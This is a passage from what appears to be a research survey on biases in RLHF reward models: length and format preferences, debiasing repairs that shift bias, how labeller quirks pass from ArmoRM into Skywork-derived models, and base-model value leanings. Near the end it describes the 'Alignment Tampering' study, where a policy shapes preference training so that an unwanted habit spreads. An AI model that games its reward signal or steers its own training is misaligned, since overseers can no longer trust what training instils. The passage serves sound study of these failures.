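Singhal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on length. On Stack, PPO with their ordinary reward model produced answers averaging 257 tokens. With a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs, the average was 148, shorter than before PPO. They also tried a reward model trained to prefer harmless answers, which gave slightly higher rewards to short ones. PPO with that model didn't lengthen answers either, so PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself.

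None of the four reports how length and format differ between policies trained with two downloaded reward models. Frick and colleagues' comparison of nine labellers and SimPO's switch from PairRM to ArmoRM come close to this design, but their main results were votes and win rates. Anyone who still has those trained policies could easily measure the length and format of their answers.

### When the evaluator shares the taste

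A final evaluation can miss the problem if the judge favors the same features. In the probes above, GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2, favored every format tested. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous of two correct solutions to a problem about a building's shadow first, but reversed the ranking once the other solution had some bold text.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length correction that most later papers use. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the question, the policy, and the difference in length between the two answers. The evaluators then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions. If a policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log odds, and the regression attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win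 rate of about 53%.

This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. But Arena users also tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers. In about 50,000 Arena comparisons, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. A judge that agrees with the Arena may therefore still favor length and formatting.

The length correction also doesn't adjust for formatting. Zhang and colleagues' three-round DPO policy, trained with a reward model they had deliberately spoiled, reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.1%, slightly above the 31.3% of Dong and colleagues' policy. Much of its gain over the starting policy may be real, since its mathematics score also rose, from 76.9 to 80.5. But the win rate alone would give a reader no reason to suspect the reward model.

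Correcting a reward model for format bias can change how it ranks chat models. When the group ranked eight chat models with a reward model corrected for bold text and lists, Llama 3 70B fell three places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two, to first. No people checked the new order, so we can tell that the ranking is sensitive to format, but not which version is right.

### Repairs and their measured effects

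Researchers have tried to repair the training data, the reward model and the reinforcement learning itself.

| Repair | Effect on the reward model | Effect on a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the data by length (Stack) | Correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09; accuracy from 70% to 62% | 148 tokens instead of 257; preferred 57% of the time |
| Adding mismatched answers (WebGPT) | Correlation from 0.72 to 0.35; accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5% | 139 tokens instead of 230; preferred 49% of the time |
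| Subtracting a length penalty during PPO (RLCD) | None | 72 tokens instead of 94; preferred 44% of the time |
| Separating quality from format | Preference for bold from 89% to 50.5%; for lists from 92.5% to 53% | Not tested |
| Counterfactual pairs | Disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% | Not tested |
| Similar scores for paraphrases | Accuracy lost on reworded Chat Hard pairs from 16.6 to 8.7 points | Preferred up to 59% of the time |

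The first three repairs are from Singhal and colleagues, and none worked in every setting they tested. Balancing helped on Stack, but on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the reward still correlated with length. With the length penalty, PPO did not raise the reward on WebGPT or Stack. The repair that uses mismatched answers trains the reward model to score replies to other questions below rejected but relevant replies. It did the least harm of the three, since it never reduced accuracy, but on RLCD the resulting policy wrote longer answers than before.

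Zhang and colleagues' method trains a reward model with two outputs that together predict the preference. An extra loss term pushes the first output to be uncorrelated with formatting and the second to be correlated with it, so that the first can serve as a format-free reward. One sentence in the paper names the second as the final reward, evidently by mistake. On RewardBench pairs without format differences, the model's Reasoning score rose from 85.1 to 89.7, and its scores in the other categories stayed within about 1.5 points of their old values. Deleting all training pairs with bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered the Chat Hard score from 71.4 to 64.4.

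Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on counterfactual pairs to stop them from rewarding features such as length and jargon. They started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. After fine-tuning, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The feature is always in the rejected answer, so the method overcorrects where the reward model was no more biased than people.

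The paraphrase method in *reWordBench* adds a penalty to the loss for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ was 10. The repaired model was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on the original Chat Hard pairs (66.4% versus 70.6%) but more accurate on the reworded ones (57.7% versus 54.1%). In best-of-64 sampling and in fine-tuning on the selected answers, Llama 3 70B consistently judged the repaired model's results better than the ordinary model's.

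### When a repair moves the bias

Reducing one bias in a reward model can strengthen another. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to remove several biases. In Zhang and colleagues' probes, its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists was stronger. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this kind of failure and demonstrate it in a trained policy in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

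They optimized Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. The only thing they varied was a penalty on length,

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each value. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels, so ordinary training was not the cause.

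The penalties were severe, however. At $\lambda = 4$, an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by as much as the gap that corresponds to a 98% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. Caveats take up tokens, so a policy penalized this heavily may sound more confident simply because it has dropped them. A milder penalty might do less damage.

The paper's theoretical argument applies beyond this experiment. A common repair estimates how strongly rewards depend on length in a fixed set of answers, then subtracts that effect. The dependence is then zero on those answers by construction, but the policy goes on to write different ones. The estimate may be wrong for the new answers, and length may relate differently to confidence or flattery. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a shifted bias and an overcorrection can all give identical scores on a fixed test set, even if the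 true reward of every answer in it is known. They reviewed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shifted bias and an overcorrection. They recommend optimizing at least two starting policies against the repaired reward model and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

Other work from 2026 also points to overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares short and long versions of answers to mathematics questions, where length can change without affecting correctness. An older DeBERTa reward model scores the long versions higher, but some leading reward models now score them lower. A policy trained on one of the leading models that penalize length could become too brief.

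Newer repairs are meant to be more selective. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text when the reward model scores an answer. It doesn't change the training, so it would suit someone who has only the downloaded weights. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. These are real answers without the artificial edits used in earlier probes, but the set is still fixed, and Lamparth and colleagues' proof applies to it too.

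## How do one reward model's quirks pass into later reward models and datasets?

A reward model's quirks can pass into later reward models when developers use it to label training data or start training from its weights. Reward models also inherit some biases from the language models they are built on, so two reward models with the same base can have similar biases even if their developers share no data. The best-documented chain runs from ArmoRM through a family of synthetic datasets called Magpie to Skywork's first reward models, and from there to several others near the top of RewardBench.

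### What went into ArmoRM

ArmoRM itself starts from another reward model. As Wang, Xiong and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), they took the Llama 3 8B reward model that Dong and colleagues had trained and froze its weights. They added one linear layer, which turns the frozen model's internal representation of an answer into 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then reads the prompt and decides how much each rating counts:

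$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

The weights $g_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. They depend on the prompt, so safety can get the most weight for a dangerous prompt and helpfulness for a mathematics problem. Because the backbone stayed frozen, ArmoRM can only recombine features that the earlier reward model had learned.

The ratings used to train ArmoRM came from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples. GPT-4 rated the 240,000 from UltraFeedback, while 200 people in the United States rated the 35,000 from HelpSteer. ArmoRM's frozen backbone had been trained on Preference 700K, and Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of that dataset's labels. ArmoRM's scores therefore reflected the preferences of OpenAI's models before anyone used it as a labeller.

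The $\lambda_i$ term corrects for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ to give the corrected rating zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Lamparth and colleagues' objection to such corrections applies here too, since a correlation that is zero on one set of answers need not be zero on another. The Magpie answers that ArmoRM later scored came from different language models than the UltraFeedback answers did.

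### From ArmoRM's scores to Skywork's training data

Each Magpie dataset contains questions that a Llama model generated, with five answers to each. In the versions Skywork used, the answer with the highest ArmoRM score was labeled "chosen" and the one with the lowest was labeled "rejected".

| Magpie dataset | Model that wrote it | Pairs available | Pairs Skywork kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 50,000 | 27,785 |
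| Pro (Llama 3.1) | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 98,000 | 29,682 |
| Pro (Llama 3) | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 98,000 | 2,030 |
| Air | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98,000 | 42 |

Skywork kept 59,539 pairs, which make up 73% of the 81,973 pairs in its first dataset. GPT-4 labelled another 10%, and people labelled the remaining 17%.

ArmoRM also influenced which pairs Skywork kept. Liu and colleagues scored each pair by averaging ArmoRM's scores for its two answers, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. They noticed that answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama often scored higher than answers from the two 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so they subtracted 0.1 from every score in the Air dataset and 0.05 from those in the older Pro dataset, which put the models in the order they expected.

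These numbers are large on ArmoRM's scale. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces software for examining reward models' internals, found that ArmoRM's average score gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the quality tested, compared with 4 to 10 points for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Subtracting 0.1 therefore moved the Air scores by at least as much as the typical difference between a better and a worse answer.

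Liu and colleagues thought that ArmoRM might be less reliable on answers from larger models, but there are other possible explanations. Each model generated its own questions, so the smaller model's may have been easier. ArmoRM's backbone also started from Llama 3 8B, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model's family. Liu and colleagues did not test these explanations or look for the best size of correction.

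The correction changed which pairs entered the dataset but none of the labels, because subtracting 0.1 from both answers' scores doesn't change which one scores higher. If ArmoRM overrated a feature of one answer, such as bold text, that error stayed in the dataset.

Skywork also used its own reward model for some of the filtering. For the safety data, the researchers kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model ordered correctly, because including the others had reduced the model's general accuracy by more than it improved safety. People had labelled the 6,709 pairs that were kept, but a reward model trained partly on ArmoRM's labels selected them. Counting the Magpie pairs, reward models selected 81% of the final dataset.

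### How much of a labeller's bias survives

A later reward model learns a labeller's consistent errors more easily than its random ones, because random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs. Suppose a labeller adds a bonus $b$ to any answer with bold text, and only one answer in each pair has it. If the difference in quality between the two answers follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the bold answer becomes the chosen one with probability

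$$\Phi(b/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bonus of 0.02 gives 54% when $s$ is 0.2, but 84% when $s$ is 0.02. The label records only which answer won, so a tiny preference can decide most of the close comparisons, and a reward model trained on them may learn a much stronger preference than the labeller had. Pairing the best of five answers with the worst probably limits this effect, because it leaves fewer close comparisons.

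Skywork's models did not simply copy ArmoRM. Both original models beat ArmoRM by more than 10 points on RewardBench's Chat Hard section. The other 27% of the data probably helped, especially OffsetBias, whose rejected answers look polished but contain errors. Format preferences don't match closely either. ArmoRM was neutral about lists in the probes by Zhang and colleagues, but reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on Skywork's data strongly favored structured answers. The two groups used different probes, but their results don't support tracing that preference to ArmoRM.

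A direct test would be to relabel the Magpie answers with another reward model, retrain Skywork's model on the new labels, and compare the retrained model's preferences with the original's. Liu and colleagues compared datasets and loss functions but not labellers, so their report shows where the labels came from but not how many of ArmoRM's particular biases its successors learned.

### Reward models built on Skywork's

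Later developers reused Skywork's weights as well as its data. Lou, Yan and colleagues introduced URM (*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, 2024), which predicts a range of plausible ratings for an answer instead of a single value. They built one version from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and another from FsfairX, and trained both on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings that Skywork had already used.

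| Starting weights | RewardBench before | Trained to predict single values | Trained to predict ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 92.5 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| FsfairX | 84.4 | 88.3 | 89.9 |

After the same training, the Skywork version scored three points higher than the FsfairX version, so its starting weights accounted for much of its score. The new method added only 0.4 points to the Skywork model's original score. Lou and colleagues say the other variants did not improve on Skywork because HelpSteer2 was used repeatedly.

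QRM is even more closely connected to earlier reward models. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) keeps a backbone frozen, as ArmoRM does, and trains small layers on top to predict the distribution of each rating. A gating network modelled on ArmoRM's combines these distributions. The first QRM used Llama 3 8B. For the later QRM-Gemma-2-27B, Dorka used Skywork's cleaned 27-billion-parameter reward model as the backbone and Skywork's cleaned preference pairs to train the gating network.

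Others reused only the data. The model page for Ray2333's *GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft* lists Skywork's cleaned pairs as a training dataset, and ArmoRM had labelled about 70% of those pairs.

| Reward model | Started from | Connection to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 8B reward model | Labelled the Magpie pairs |
| Skywork-Reward, first series | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Gemma 2 27B | Trained mostly on ArmoRM's labels |
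| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model | Inherited Skywork's weights |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork's cleaned 27-billion-parameter reward model | Inherited Skywork's weights and reused its pairs |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 2B | Reused Skywork's cleaned pairs |

### What the base model contributes

Reward models trained on the same preference data can still reward different values. Exhaustive token search, a method from 2025, reveals these differences by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt. Sorting the scores shows the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling from a policy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the earlier results.

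The original experiment had ten leading reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. Another, from the same developer and trained on the same preference data but based on Meta's Llama, scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten, the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed. That figure describes differences between reward models, not the share of any particular reward that the base determines.

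For the 2026 experiment, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used dictionaries in which psychologists had sorted words by the values those words express. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. The two groups overlap a great deal, since if their rankings followed normal distributions with equal spread, a random ranking from the group with the higher average would be higher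 than one from the other group only about 61% of the time.

The contrast is also relative, since even the Llama-based models' top answers included more words about relationships (communion) than about individual achievement (agency). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens, while Gemma-based models had 5 and 0.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst thing, as one would expect from a real difference in values. But they ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher as both the best and the worst thing, which may mean only that they give those words high scores whatever the question.

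Most of the ten reward models belong to the chain described above. Three are Skywork's own, at least four others used its weights or data, and ArmoRM labelled most of that data. Shared data makes it easier to attribute the remaining differences to the base model, but it also means that the ten results are not all independent evidence. For example, two of the four Gemma-based models are Skywork's 27-billion-parameter models, and a third is the QRM built from one of them.

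### Following the difference through training

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models that the reward models were built on. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to agency and communion words as answers. The difference was present in the chat versions and also in the pretrained versions, which had not yet had any preference training.

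They also looked for the tokens that best separate the two language models. A plain comparison of log probabilities mostly finds junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. A token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only 0.000003. A token that falls from 40% under Gemma to 10% under Llama has a weighted score of −0.35. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" the second lowest. The marker that starts bold text had the lowest, so the two base models also differ in how readily they format an answer. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, which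 ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The best evidence that reward models inherit these leanings comes from training runs in which only the base model changed. The group trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on Skywork's cleaned pairs, with identical settings, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models' agency and communion rankings was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 9,578 steps. Each step used 16 pairs, so the gap stopped narrowing before the models had trained on the whole dataset once.

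The researchers repeated the training with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preference pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback, and the final gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the dataset grew. They estimate that substantially reducing the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than Skywork's whole first dataset.

That figure does not hold for every model. When the group added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, that model favored communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with Llama persisted at the largest data size. Two existing GRM reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But their training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. The group's own runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights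 and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the bias, or remove it with less data.

### From reward scores to policies

None of these experiments trained a policy. Christian and colleagues describe the differences in top-scoring tokens as meaningful for "downstream LLM behavior", but they infer this from what a policy would do if it optimized those scores. Their evidence consists of reward models' rankings of very short answers. The 2025 work found similar patterns in near-optimal answers of two and nine tokens, which are still much shorter than a normal chatbot reply.

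Rankings alone are also not enough to predict how far a policy would move, because the shift in odds under PPO, $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, depends on the size of the reward difference $\Delta r$. Suppose a policy answers "Love" three times as often as "Freedom", and the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, "Freedom" would become about two and a half times as common as "Love". With $\beta = 0.5$, it would be only about half as common, even though the reward model's ranking is the same.

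To test whether a policy picks up its reward model's leaning toward agency or communion words, researchers could train the same starting policy with Skywork's Llama and Gemma reward models, which learned from the same preference pairs, and measure those words in its ordinary answers. These two models differ in size as well as family, so a pair of the same size would be better. The result would matter to developers who follow the advice to use a reward model from the same lineage as the policy for PPO, because the starting policy and the reward model would probably have the same leaning and neither would correct the other.

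### Why agreement between relatives is weaker evidence

Researchers often use several reward models to check one result. This works best when their errors are independent. If $m$ reward models have errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of them has an error correlation of $\rho$, the error in their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging four independent reward models reduces the variance to a quarter of a single model's. If the models have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging four reduces it only to 0.7, a smaller reduction than two independent models would give. Adding more models with the same correlation could not bring it below 0.6.

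Common ancestry is a reason to suspect that reward models share errors, but it doesn't show how many they share. Related models may work quite differently inside. *reward-lens* recorded the layer by which half of the final gap between two answers' scores had formed. In Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, this consistently happened about 90% of the way through the network, while in ArmoRM it happened earlier and varied much more between pairs. The paper attributes this difference to ArmoRM's separate ratings and gating network. To find out whether two reward models make the same mistakes, researchers need to compare them on answers whose quality they know from another source.

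Which related reward models are unsuitable for comparison depends on the error being looked for. Comparing Skywork's Llama and Gemma reward models is useful for finding biases from the base model, because the two share training data but have different bases. However, the comparison could miss biases from ArmoRM, which may have reached both models through the labels. Similarly, if a group trains a policy on ArmoRM's labels and then reports a higher reward from Skywork's model, part of the improvement may reflect preferences that ArmoRM and Skywork's model share.

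### A test case with four outside reward models

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested whether a policy could cause preference training to strengthen an unwanted habit, using four public reward models as outside references. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that did not.

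GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When people judged a similar set, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's pairs learned to reward the word itself. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. PPO against this reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%.

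The outside models were Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-SARM-4B, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and QRM-Gemma-2-27B. None of them favored the word "AI" in the matched answers, but when they picked the best of several answers from the altered policy, the share that mentioned it still rose.

| Reward model | Matched answers: "AI" version wins | Matched answers: average penalty for "AI" | Policy's own answers: average lead of those with "AI" |
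|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | 24.2% | 4.5 | 31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The last two columns are comparable only within a row, because each reward model has its own scale. In every row, the policy's answers with "AI" outscored those without it by about three to seven times the penalty for the word. They were so much better in other respects that the reward model still selected them despite the penalty.

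Hahm and colleagues correctly call the four models independent of the altered policy. The researchers planted the bias in their own policy, and it reached their reward model through pairs built from that policy's answers. The four models had not trained on those pairs, so the bias could not reach them through their common ancestry. One reward model that doesn't favor the word is also enough for the experiment to show that such a model can still amplify it.

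The four models are related. URM started from Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter reward model, QRM started from its cleaned 27-billion-parameter one, and Skywork V2 comes from the same developer. Judging by their names, three of the four also have a Llama base. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of how reward models in general would respond than agreement among four unrelated models would be. The paper calls them "unbiased", which is too strong, since all four scored the version with "AI" lower in most matched pairs. They may all penalize unnecessary repetition, which would be reasonable, or they may share some less useful preference learned from their common training data.

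The paper has better support from outside this family. GPT-4.1 also preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of similar comparisons, and in the human survey, people tended to choose the policy's answers with "AI" when those were the better ones. Using these references would have been a more serious problem if the planted habit had been one ArmoRM already favored, such as bold text. URM and QRM could then have picked up the bias they were supposed to check for through Skywork's training data.
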